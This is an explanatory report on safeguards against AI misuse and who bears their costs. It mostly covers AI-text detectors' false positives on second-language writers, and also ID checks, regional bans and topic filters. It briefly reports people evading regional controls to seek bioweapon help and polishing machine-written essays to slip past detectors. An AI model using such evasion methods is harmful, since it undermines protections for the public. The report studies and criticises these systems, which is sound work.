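# Who bears the costs of safeguards against AI misuse

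## What are the safeguards, and how can they cost people who do nothing wrong?

Safeguards against AI misuse are measures that companies, universities and governments use to stop or expose harmful or forbidden uses of AI. Some check text, as when a university runs an essay through software that estimates whether a machine wrote it. Some check people, by requiring a passport or a bank card from an approved country. Others screen exchanges between the user and the AI model and interrupt when a question is about pathogens or computer break-ins.

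Most people who encounter these safeguards are not misusing anything. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, introduced a verification step that required a government-issued ID from organisations that build on its models. IT Brew (2025) reported that OpenAI did this because "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its rules, but the majority had to provide ID too. With nearly every safeguard, the operator cannot tell in advance who means harm, so it burdens a large group to catch or deter a few people inside it.

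### The kinds of safeguard

An AI-text detector is software that scores how likely it is that an AI model wrote a given text. It is mainly used to catch students who hand in machine-written work as their own. Turnitin, best known for its plagiarism checker, released a detector in April 2023, and by mid-May it had processed 38.5 million submissions, according to K-12 Dive. Detectors like this one analyse only the writing itself. With a watermark, the AI company steers its model's word choices into a hidden statistical pattern, which a matching tool later looks for. Watermarks spread in 2026. InfoQ (2026) described one that covers every way of using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and an October update to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced an extension of watermarking to text in the EU, to comply with the EU's AI Act. Universities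 gain little from this so far. OpenAI's *Content Provenance API* programme offers the company's text detector to research organisations but excludes academic-integrity cases.

In an identity check, a company asks for an official document, often with a live selfie, before it grants or continues access. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* gives the purpose as preventing abuse, enforcing the company's usage policy and meeting legal obligations. Requiring a document makes it harder for a banned person to return under another name. Payment and phone checks serve the same purpose more crudely. Texting a code to a phone number, or accepting cards only from certain countries, hinders people who open accounts in bulk or sign up from a place the company does not serve. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic's help pages advised customers with a declined card to consult a list of supported billing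 locations and make sure the billing address matched the card's country.

Country restrictions are more sweeping. People may use a company's AI service only in its supported regions, the countries and territories where the company officially offers it. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) warns that authoritarian governments can force firms under their control to share data or work with intelligence services. Such firms could also use Claude for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Governments impose similar restrictions. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how Washington ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and how the company temporarily disabled both worldwide in response.

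The last type of safeguard is the filter, a classifier (a smaller automated system) that reads requests and answers and blocks those on dangerous topics, chiefly weapons and cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 could give malicious actors biological capabilities they could not find elsewhere. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes a company report of five cases in which users got round the regional controls and disguised the purpose of their research. Doctors and security engineers ask similar questions for good reasons, so companies pair filters with vetted access, which loosens filters or opens a restricted model to approved users. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* does this for security professionals whose work, such as malware analysis, would otherwise set off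 the filter.

### What an honest person can lose

False accusations do the most visible damage. When an AI detector wrongly flags a student's work, the student has to prove they didn't cheat. Annie Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, acknowledged in THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) that each such mistake involves "a real student who may have put real effort" into the work. AI companies can also wrongly accuse users. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to limit, suspend or terminate an account when it suspects a violation.

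Safeguards can also shut people out of a service without accusing them of anything, because of where they live or because they lack the right card or document. OpenAI sometimes asks ordinary users for a government ID to confirm that they are eligible, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* rules out exceptions.

Even people who pass the checks face inconvenience and lose some privacy. OpenAI and Anthropic both require the physical document and refuse scans and digital IDs, which is awkward for anyone whose driving licence is on their phone. The images from an Anthropic check go to Persona, an outside verification firm, which stores them and lets Anthropic view them, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic promises not to train models on this data or share it for marketing, but a company the person did not choose still holds a copy of their ID. Vetted access requires more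 time and disclosure. Applicants to the Cyber Verification Program describe their security work, wait about seven business days for a reply, and normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse.

Safeguards can also leave people with a worse or more expensive tool. When a request triggers Fable 5's biology filter, it goes to Opus 5, an older model that is less capable in biology, and the user gets a poorer answer. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* guidance likewise warns that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate activity and reroute it. To get the stronger tool back for security work, an individual needs OpenAI's trusted access, which requires a paid plan and at least one hardware security key (a small physical device for logging in), according to an OpenAI troubleshooting page. Someone who can't or won't meet those terms may turn to an open-weight model, which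 anyone who owns a capable enough machine can download and run without the maker's account checks.

### Burdens from errors and burdens from rules

Any of these costs can come about in two ways. A safeguard can make an error, as when a detector scores a student's own essay as machine-written. It can also work exactly as its operator intended and still shut out a whole group of honest people. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic's rules, which bar companies registered in an unsupported region and also their employees, even those who live in a supported one. The rules therefore shut out someone who lives in Berlin and works for a company registered in Russia, without any mistake about who that person is.

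The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An appeal can undo an error and better software can make errors rarer, but neither helps the employee in Berlin. More accurate enforcement would make things worse for such people, since it would miss fewer of them.

In October 2026 Meduza reported that Claude users said they had lost their accounts after verification showed a Russian passport. Yet the published rules, as Meduza lists them, depend on where people are, where their employer is registered and who controls the company, not on citizenship. A Russian in a supported region who lost an account after verification may have been banned by mistake, under a stricter practice than the published one, or for an unrelated reason, and an outsider has no good way to tell which.

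A company can decide in advance to accept a filter's errors. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would stop many legitimate users, because it judged that misuse in this field could be catastrophic. A blocked question about a blood test was therefore an error the company had already accepted. In August 2026 it retrained the filter, and in its own tests the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. The filter still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, which the company calls a safety margin. It also still blocks professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, but this is because the company's rules restrict that work, not because the filter makes mistakes.

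### Thresholds and false positives

Detectors and many filters produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system flags a case. Raising the threshold reduces false positives, where the system flags an honest person or human-written text, but increases false negatives, where it misses misuse. Turnitin counts a document as AI-written when its score is above 20%, according to the University of Melbourne's page *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool*. The company found in 2023 that false positives were more common below that threshold, and it began marking those scores with an asterisk, K-12 Dive reported.

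The false-positive rate is the share of honest cases that a system wrongly flags. Turnitin puts its own at less than 1%. A student or teacher looking at a flag needs to know the share of all flags that are wrong, which the false-positive rate alone does not show.

An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector, 8,000 from first-language writers and 2,000 from second-language writers. AI wrote 10% of the essays in each group, which leaves 7,200 honest essays from first-language writers and 1,800 from second-language writers. The detector catches 800 of the 1,000 AI-written essays. The table compares a false-positive rate of 1% for everyone with rates of 1% for first-language writers and 5% for second-language writers.

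| Invented figures | 1% for everyone | 1% first-language, 5% second-language |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on honest first-language writers | 72 | 72 |
| Flags on honest second-language writers | 18 | 90 |
| Flags on machine-written essays | 800 | 800 |
| All flags | 890 | 962 |
| Share of all flags that are wrong | 10% | 17% |

Even with a 1% false-positive rate for everyone, one accusation in ten is false, because honest essays outnumber dishonest ones nine to one. With the unequal rates, second-language writers make up a fifth of the honest students but receive more than half of the false accusations (90 of 162). Flags on second-language writers' essays are wrong 36% of the time (90 of 250), compared with 10% for first-language writers (72 of 712).

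The result also depends on how common cheating is, which statisticians call the base rate. Write *H* for the number of honest essays, *M* for machine-written ones, *f* for the false-positive rate and *r* for the share of machine-written essays that the detector catches. Then:

share of flags that are wrong = (*f* × *H*) / (*f* × *H* + *r* × *M*)

As *M* shrinks, the share of flags that are wrong rises towards one. If the same detector is used with the unequal rates from the example, but only 2% of students cheat, it produces about 176 wrong flags and 160 right ones, so most of its accusations are false.

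The number of false positives also depends on volume. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) notes that watermarks have a low false-positive rate but would still produce many false positives across large volumes of text. If 30 million of Turnitin's first 38.5 million submissions were human-written, a rate of 1% would have meant 300,000 wrong flags in six weeks. The problem is probably worst for filters on dangerous topics. Very few people who ask about pathogens want a weapon, so even an excellent filter will mostly stop people who don't.

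### How to tell whether one group pays more

A disparity is a difference between groups in how often or how heavily a safeguard burdens their honest members. To show one in a detector, a researcher has to collect texts that humans certainly wrote, from both groups and of a similar kind and length, run them through the detector at the same threshold, and compare the two false-positive rates. Raw counts of flags aren't enough, since one group might use AI more. An overall false-positive rate can hide a disparity. In the invented university, rates of 0.5% for first-language writers and 3% for second-language writers produce 36 and 54 wrong flags, a total of 90 in 9,000, or 1%. The vendor could truthfully advertise 1% while second-language writers faced six times the risk of first-language writers.

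The samples also have to be large. When Epoch AI, a research institute, tested several commercial detectors, Pangram flagged none of 495 human-written passages. By a common rule of thumb (three divided by the sample size), that good result only rules out a false-positive rate above roughly 0.6%. The test included 165 passages each of blog posts, fiction and scientific writing, so the ceiling for each type is 1.8%. A split by the writer's first language would need at least as many texts in each group, and preferably far more.

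Operators seldom publish such figures. Turnitin's headline number covers all writers together, and the University of Melbourne's site gives only staff access to the company's white paper on accuracy. Anthropic's 85% improvement is a single figure for all users. Both AI companies' identity pages explain in detail why a check might fail, including blurry photos and expired documents, but give no failure rates, either overall or by country or document type. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* adds that staff cannot manually override a result and that the company gives no further details about a specific decision. Outsiders can buy a detector and test it on essays whose authors they know, but they can't test an identity check this way because only the company sees who applied and who failed.

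## Why would a detector mistake a second-language writer for a machine?

Outsiders have tested AI-text detectors more than any other safeguard, and the best-known result is that detectors flag non-native English writers far more often than native speakers. The usual explanation is that second-language writers tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their prose more predictable, and that detectors treat predictable prose as a sign of a machine. Research since 2023 supports part of this explanation and contradicts the rest.

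### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model predicts text one step at a time. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) A detector can run a finished text through such a model and record the probability of each word that the writer actually chose. The surprise of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a near-certain word scores close to zero and an unlikely one scores high. The detector then takes the average over all *N* words:

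average surprise = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *P*(word *i*, given all the words before it)

Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, call this average "entropy". Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average, so the two measures rank texts in the same order. A perplexity of 50 means that the model's average uncertainty equaled that of a choice among 50 equally likely words.

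Take two sentences that both begin "She drank". The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Continuation | Probability of each word | Average surprise | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cup of tea | 0.4, 0.25, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.83 | 2.3 |
| a thimble of brine | 0.4, 0.0005, 0.8, 0.001 | 3.91 | 50 |

The words "thimble" and "brine" account for over 90% of the total surprise in the second sentence. A writer who doesn't know such words, or doesn't risk using them, will produce more sentences like the first.

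Language models write by choosing probable words, so their output tends to score low on surprise. Al Ali and colleagues measured an average surprise of 3.30 for a sample of published Czech writing, mostly from newspapers and magazines, and 2.14 for imitations of it by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The simplest detectors pick a cut-off between two such averages and flag any text below it. But human writing varies a lot by genre. In the same measurements, Czech Wikipedia articles written by people averaged 2.4, and university thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT averaged 2.34. A cut-off halfway between 3.30 and 2.14 would flag most of the Wikipedia articles and abstracts.

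### Comparing models and learning from examples

How surprising a text is also depends on its prompt, which a detector usually doesn't know. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. If a user asks GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara astrophysicist, the answer is full of unlikely combinations of words, so it looks human to a detector that measures only surprise. The prompt "1, 2, 3," leads to "4, 5, 6", which has very low perplexity whoever writes it.

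Their detector, Binoculars, deals with this by running two similar language models over the text and comparing their probabilities:

Binoculars score = average surprise of the text ÷ average surprise of one model at the other's predictions for the same text

The denominator estimates how surprising a machine's choices would be in that context. Human writers stray further from a model's predictions than a closely related model does, so human text scores around 1, and Binoculars classifies anything below 0.901 as machine-written. It correctly flagged the capybara passage, which scored 0.73. Some human texts also fall below the threshold because language models have more or less memorised them, such as the US Constitution, which scored 0.76.

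Hans and colleagues also tested Binoculars on essays that English learners had posted on a web forum. It classified 99.67% of them correctly, or about one wrong flag in 300, and did equally well on versions with corrected grammar. They were testing their own tool and had no native-speaker essays for comparison, but the result suggests that a detector can use word probabilities without flagging many second-language writers.

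Most detectors are instead classifiers, which learn from large sets of human and machine texts, each labelled correctly. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, describes two ways to build one. Developers can choose measurable features, such as perplexity or sentence length, and train a program to separate the two sets by those features. Or they can continue training an existing language model directly on the labelled texts, without choosing the features themselves. The second method is usually a little more accurate, but it is hard to find out why it classifies a text as it does, and it can fail badly on kinds of writing that were absent from the training texts.

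A classifier learns whatever distinguishes the human writing from the machine writing in its training data, so its errors depend on which samples were included. When Hao, who works at the testing organisation ETS, trained detectors on essays by various OpenAI models, those trained on the older models were generally poor at recognising essays by GPT-5. The choice of human samples matters just as much. If they include few second-language writers, the classifier has little basis for judging such writers, and their habits could push the score either way. The person reading the result can't check whether this has happened. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that a detector returns only a label and a score, whereas a plagiarism checker can point to the copied source.

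### The study that raised the alarm

The concern about second-language writers goes back to *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). In March 2023 the Stanford team ran seven widely used detectors, including GPTZero, Originality.AI and one from OpenAI, on two sets of essays. The first was 91 practice or exam essays for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, from a Chinese educational forum. All dated from 2020 or earlier, so ChatGPT could not have written them. The second was 88 essays by American eighth-graders, aged 13 or 14.

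Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors 'biased against non-native English speakers'* (2023) reports average false-positive rates, from the journal version of the study, of 61.3% on the TOEFL essays and 5.1% on the American essays. Liang and colleagues called the detectors' accuracy on the American essays near-perfect, though a 5.1% rate still means wrongly flagging about one honest pupil in twenty. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had markedly lower perplexity than the rest.

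The team then tested the vocabulary explanation. When they asked ChatGPT to make the word choice in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the average false-positive rate fell from 61% to 12%. When they asked it to simplify the word choice in the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, the rate rose from 5% to 57%. As expected, perplexity rose in the first case and fell in the second.

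The TOEFL half of this experiment is more convincing than the American half. ChatGPT had simplified the American essays, so some of the new flags may have been correct, since the detectors could have picked up traces of its rewriting. That objection doesn't apply to the TOEFL essays, which the detectors flagged less often after ChatGPT rewrote them. Similar rewriting also hid text that ChatGPT had written itself. When the team had it write college admission essays and then polish them with literary language, the highest detection rate fell from 100% to 13%.

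The team also ran a check that didn't involve detectors, using 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline came before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity than the others, even after the team adjusted for the papers' review scores. The evidence is fairly weak (a p-value of about 0.03), and an author's country is a rough stand-in for their first language, but the result is consistent with the earlier findings.

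Chance can't explain a gap of 56 percentage points, even with samples this small. The harder problem is that the two groups differed in much more than first language. One group was test-takers writing in a set exam format, and the other was schoolchildren, whose spelling and grammar mistakes would make their essays less predictable. Some of the gap probably reflects age and task. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written Russian, raises the same possibility more generally. If scores rise when writing conditions are more regimented, an apparent difference between groups may partly reflect the conditions in which they usually write.

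The 91 essays also came from a single forum in one country, and the detectors dated from early 2023. Most relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Liang and colleagues described their work as a pilot study and asked for larger ones.

### Grammar errors pull the other way

Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech, using 450 essays by foreigners who had studied the language for at least two years and 450 essays of matching length by native pupils. The learners' essays had a higher average surprise than the pupils', 3.48 against 3.19, so second-language prose is not always more predictable.

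The reason is errors, because a wrong ending or a misspelling is an improbable word and sharply raises the surprise. In the invented example, a learner might write "She drank a cup from tea". If "from" has a probability of 0.002 and "tea" then drops to 0.05, the average surprise rises from 0.83 to 2.88 and perplexity from 2.3 to about 18, although the vocabulary is as plain as before. Limited vocabulary makes second-language writing more predictable, while mistakes make it less so. Czech nouns, adjectives and verbs take many endings, which gives a learner more chances to make mistakes than English does, and in Czech the mistakes had the larger effect.

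Skill also changes the balance. A small group of advanced learners averaged 2.97, well below the other learners and not significantly different from the 2.85 average for native speakers aged 16 to 18. Studies of other learners have found changes in both directions. *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* cites work by Cong in which surprise falls as learners improve, as it did in Czech. *Learning to Write Rationally* (2024) reports that surprise in non-native writers' essays rises towards the native level. Both patterns make sense if improving writers lose errors and gain vocabulary at different speeds.

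The Czech team also tested three kinds of detector. They built two themselves, one that relies on word frequencies and one made by further training a Czech language model on labelled texts. The third was Plagramme, a commercial product whose maker gave them access. The table shows the false-positive rates.

| Detector | Learners | Native pupils | Advanced learners | Native, aged 16–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
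| Word frequencies | 8.7% | 6.2% | 24.1% | 24.1% |
| Further-trained language model | 32.6% | 37.7% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Plagramme | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% |

No detector was consistently biased against learners. The two custom-built detectors performed poorly overall, having been trained mainly on newspapers and magazines, and the second did particularly badly on older and more advanced writers, both learners and native speakers.

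An early version of the second detector seemed biased against learners. It wrongly flagged 48% of their essays and only 28% of the native pupils'. But the native pupils' essays contained non-breaking spaces, an invisible character that keeps two words on the same line. When the team replaced these with ordinary spaces, the rate for native pupils rose to 58%. The apparent language bias seems to have arisen because the detector treated a rare character as a sign of a human author.

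The samples were small, though, which weakens the finding of "no systematic bias." Each advanced group had 29 essays, and the team ran Plagramme on 100 essays from each of the larger groups, so the difference between 2% and 1% is one essay. Samples of this size can rule out a gap as large as the one in the Stanford study, but not a gap of a few percentage points.

### The same manuscripts, thirteen different answers

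Comparisons between groups of writers are hard to interpret because the groups may also differ in other ways. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) avoided this problem in *Style as a Confound* by comparing two versions of each text. Their data came from Wordvice, an editing company, and consisted of 135,389 documents by non-native English writers, each before and after editing by a native speaker. Just over half were academic papers and more than a third were admission essays. The author and the content stayed the same, so a change in a detector's score had to come from the editing.

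The researchers ran 13 publicly available detectors on both versions. Their baseline was documents from 2018 to 2022, which they could safely treat as human work. False-positive rates on the same unedited texts ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a detector based on how highly a language model ranks each word. Two classifiers, RADAR and MAGE, flagged 88% and 17%.

The highest figures are less alarming than they look. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. For the detector that uses average surprise directly, this meant flagging any manuscript with an average below 5, which was 99.8% of them. Al Ali and colleagues, using a different language model, found averages between 2.3 and 3.5 for every kind of human text they tried, including native speakers' work. A cut-off of 5 would flag nearly all human writing, whoever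 wrote it. Park and colleagues warn against reading much into the absolute rates.

After editing, the false-positive rate of Fast-DetectGPT, which works from word probabilities, rose from 25% to 32%, while MAGE's fell from 17% to 8%. Heavier editing tended to move scores further, and scores from detectors that rely on word predictability mostly shifted towards "machine". Park and colleagues suggest that editing makes text more predictable, which fits the Czech finding that errors make it less so. It is less clear why MAGE's scores moved the other way. A researcher who pays for editing before submitting a paper may therefore raise or lower the risk of a flag, depending on which detector the reader uses.

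The effects were usually modest, reaching the conventional level of practical importance in only seven of the 13 detectors, and the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in how scores changed. The study can't show a disparity because it has no native writers for comparison. It also contains no machine-written texts, so a detector that never flagged anything would have scored a perfect 0%. None of the 13 was a commercial product. Jeong works for Wordvice, which supplied the data and sells the kind of editing under study. A firm whose customers' papers get flagged has an interest in showing that detectors are unreliable, but the comparison is simple enough that this is unlikely to have changed the direction of the results.

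### How much of the perplexity explanation survives

The link between vocabulary and predictability holds up for the English essays that started the debate. When Al Ali and colleagues re-measured the Stanford team's texts with a newer language model, the average surprise was still lower for the TOEFL essays (2.5) than for the American ones (2.99). A detector that relies heavily on predictability will penalise writing like the TOEFL essays. The Czech essays show that this pattern doesn't hold for all second-language writing, since a group that makes enough mistakes can look more human than native speakers do.

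The claim about how detectors work has held up less well. In Stanford HAI's *AI-Detectors Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), James Zou, the study's senior author, explained that detectors typically score on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. That was a fair description of many tools at the time. Al Ali and colleagues found only weak correlations, 0.2 at most on average, between a text's average surprise and the scores of the three detectors they tested. The weak correlation proves little about Plagramme's Czech results, because Plagramme flagged so few human texts that there was hardly anything to explain. But they also ran Plagramme on the Stanford essays, where it flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones, and the correlation with surprise was still close to zero. If low perplexity had caused those flags, the more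 predictable essays should have received higher scores.

So a large gap remained in English even though its supposed cause had mostly disappeared. The most likely alternative explanation is the training data. A classifier that has seen few honest essays by language learners, or few in the set format of an English test, may mistake their style for a machine's without measuring predictability. Hao points to studies by ETS colleagues which found, on a large dataset, that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native writers. This fits the training-data explanation but doesn't prove it. Dropping perplexity, as Zou urged developers to do, won't by itself make a detector fair, and testers have to measure the size of the gap in each product.

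## How often do today's detectors wrongly flag non-native English writers?

The leading commercial detectors now flag almost no full-length human texts. It is harder to tell whether this is equally true for second-language writers, because most testers don't separate them from other writers.

### Commercial detectors on human writing in general

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020 and on imitations of them by four language models. The passages came from news stories, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of customer review. Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai were commercial detectors, and RoBERTa was a free classifier trained on GPT-2 output. With the threshold at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai about 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% and RoBERTa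 95%.

The detectors made more errors on shorter texts. On Amazon reviews, which averaged 80 words, GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4%, Originality.ai 1.7% and Pangram 0.5%, even though the researchers had picked the best threshold for each tool.

A threshold of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing in every detector, because each company has its own scoring scale. To compare the tools fairly, Jabarian and Imas capped the false-positive rate in advance. They ran each detector on known human texts and raised its threshold until it flagged no more than, say, 0.5% of them. Then they measured how much AI text it still caught. Pangram was the only tool that met the 0.5% cap without becoming much worse at catching AI text. GPTZero and Originality.ai did poorly under the strictest caps and much better at 1%. RoBERTa missed most AI text even under the loosest cap.

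A detector can meet a cap on its overall rate of wrong flags and still wrongly flag one group much more often than others. On 1,992 passages, a cap of 0.5% allows nine wrong flags. If second-language writers had written 200 of the passages, all nine flags could have fallen on them, a rate of 4.5%. Jabarian and Imas did not separate writers by first language, and about half of their passages were excerpts from English novels published before 2000, which have little in common with a learner's essay.

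Newer versions did about as well in 2026. In Epoch AI's test, GPTZero and Pangram flagged none of the 495 human passages. Originality.ai flagged 19, and 16 of those were fiction, a tenth of the fiction sample. It had flagged only about two passages in the earlier test, even though half of that collection was fiction, so a good result on one set of texts doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

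Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, ran Pangram on 5,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, an American journal. Pangram flagged one, which puts the true rate of wrong flags for such texts below about 0.11%. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram and GPTZero on 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and neither tool flagged any.

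None of the three teams reported results for second-language writers separately. Epoch AI chose well-known authors. Many of the scientists probably learned English as a second language, but their abstracts, unlike a first-year student's essay, had been through a journal's editorial process. The figures also go out of date quickly. On 30 September 2026, Pangram's maker retired the version that Nakajima and Mizuno tested.

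### What the companies report for second-language writers

The companies do publish figures for second-language writers. *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?* (Emi, 2025) reports that Pangram, the product of Emi's own company, wrongly flagged eight of 25,021 texts (0.032%) from four public collections of writing by English learners. Emi calls this "not significantly higher" than Pangram's general rate of 0.01%. At the general rate, Pangram would have flagged two or three of these texts, so there may be a real difference between the groups. If so, Pangram wrongly flags about three in 10,000 texts by English learners, compared with one in 10,000 generally.

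According to Emi, Pangram avoids errors on learners' writing because its training data includes a lot of it. The company trains the detector on English text from foreign websites, informal writing from social media and text in many other languages. It also searches for the human texts that most resemble AI output and adds them to the training data. This fits the training-data explanation, although Emi reports no test of a detector trained without these texts.

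Turnitin's own false positive rates, which Emi quotes for comparison, are 1.4% for second-language writers and 1.3% for first-language writers. Both are slightly above the "less than 1%" that Turnitin advertises, perhaps because the texts were different. They apply only to texts of at least 300 words, Turnitin's minimum. Below that, Turnitin did find a significant gap between the two groups, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* notes. Pangram and GPTZero accept much shorter texts, and Jabarian and Imas obtained scores from both on passages of under 50 words.

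In 2023, detectors flagged an average of 61% of the 91 TOEFL essays in the Stanford study. Some of today's detectors have been tested on the same essays. Pangram reports flagging none of them, and GPTZero reports flagging one (1.1%) and labelling another 6.6% as possibly containing AI text. In the Czech team's test, Plagramme flagged nearly a quarter of them.

The TOEFL results are weak evidence that the two companies with good scores rarely flag non-native writers by mistake, because any developer has had access to these essays since 2023 and knows that customers will ask about them. Emi says that Pangram keeps all four collections out of its training data, but outsiders can't check this. The larger learner collections are more informative than the 91 essays, but Pangram chose them and ran the test itself.

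### Applications to a master's programme

The best independent evidence comes from an admissions office. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) analysed 7,462 applications submitted between 2020 and 2025 to a competitive US master's programme in public policy. Each applicant wrote at least five essays of about 250 to 500 words. The researchers ran the essays through GPTZero, which gave them free access, and checked their main results with Pangram. They counted an essay as AI-generated only if GPTZero labelled it "AI written" with high confidence.

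ChatGPT came out one day before the 2022 deadline, so the essays from 2020 to 2022 are almost certainly human-written. On average, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants in those years, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who submitted English test scores (TOEFL or IELTS).

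This finding is stronger evidence than the companies' figures because the essays were real, the stakes were high and the researchers didn't work for a detector company. It rules out a gap nearly as large as the one in the Stanford study, but not a small one. Only 1,580 applicants submitted English test scores over the six years. If about half of them applied before ChatGPT, a rate of 0.8% means GPTZero flagged six or seven of them, too few to show whether they faced, for instance, twice the risk of other applicants. They were also graduates applying to a selective programme, so the result may not hold for people at an earlier stage of learning English.

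After ChatGPT's release, the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay rose to 21.8% in 2023, 45.1% in 2024 and 56.1% in 2025. The programme banned AI help, and applicants signed a statement that they had not used it. In 2025, GPTZero flagged 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones.

### When the flag is right and the rule creates the disparity

If GPTZero still wrongly flagged 0.8% of honest applicants in 2025, it would have made less than one mistake per 100 international applicants, while flagging 69 of them in all. Nearly the whole difference between the two groups' flag rates, 69.3% and 38.6%, would then come from how often each group used AI. Any extra burden on international applicants would therefore come from the rule against AI help rather than from errors, because the rule applies to everyone but forbids something that international applicants use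 far more.

International applicants gain more from AI help than domestic applicants do. Isley and colleagues had a language model score every essay, and calibrated its scores to admissions officers' ratings. After ChatGPT appeared, essays improved most in grammar, style and clarity, and by 2025 the improvement was roughly twice as large for international applicants as for domestic ones. A ban on AI help therefore disadvantages a second-language writer more than a first-language writer of the same ability.

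Weak English can't fully explain the gap in AI use between international and domestic applicants. AI use was about as common among applicants with high verbal scores on the GRE, a standard admissions test, as among those with low scores. The gap was also wider than the one between applicants who submitted English test scores and those who didn't. The data don't show what else contributes to it.

Many of these applicants had broken a rule they had signed, so their case differs from that of a student who wrote every word unaided. But the "AI written" label also covers human drafts that AI rewrote, such as an essay that an applicant wrote in imperfect English and asked a chatbot to rephrase.

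AI use seems to have reduced the chance of admission. In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, applicants with AI-written essays did worse than others, but they could also have been weaker candidates. To allow for this, the researchers used double machine learning, which predicts both the number of AI-written essays and the chance of admission from about 400 other facts about each applicant, such as grades and test scores. It then checks whether applicants with more AI-written essays than predicted were admitted more or less often than predicted.

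On this estimate, each AI-written essay lowered the chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points. Applicants who used AI submitted an average of 2.32 AI-written essays, so they lost about 3.5 points. When the researchers also controlled for essay quality, the loss grew to 2.6 points per essay and about 6 points in total. They caution that unmeasured differences between applicants could still account for part of the effect. The result for 2023 alone was not statistically significant.

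The admissions office did not use a detector, so any penalty came from human readers. Isley and colleagues asked five members of the admissions staff to judge 100 essays, half of them AI-written. Given one AI essay and one human essay at random, a reader would have rated the AI essay as more likely to be AI about 70% of the time. Of the essays the readers thought were probably AI, GPTZero classed about a third as human. The readers made far more mistakes than the commercial detectors did. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for the essay's quality and for whether AI had written it. An honest applicant whose essay sounds like AI can therefore lose marks even when no detector is used. The experiment did not test whether readers suspect international applicants more often than others.

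### Free detectors, dialects and informal English

Free detectors have a much worse record. Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, assembled more than 200,000 human texts with information about their writers or style, and ran four open-source detectors on them. They did not test commercial detectors, which have done better in other tests. The researchers work for Superhuman, which makes the writing assistant Grammarly and has an interest in the subject because its customers may face accusations based on detector scores.

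Their main measure is "recall", which usually means the share of AI text that a detector catches. For human texts, it means the share correctly labelled human, so the false-positive rate is one minus recall. The table gives their results as false-positive rates.

| Human texts wrongly flagged | Desklib | E5-small | RADAR | ZipPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays, English learners | 23% | 80% | 37% | 83% |
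| School essays, other pupils | 15% | 76% | 35% | 77% |
| Singaporean English messages | 74% | 65% | 75% | 2% |
| African American English tweets | 80% | 29% | 48% | 2% |
| Standard American English, short texts | 65% | 3% | 28% | 1% |
| Informal "Gen Z" sentences | 88% | 96% | 96% | 1% |
| The same sentences in standard English | 59% | 45% | 70% | 3% |

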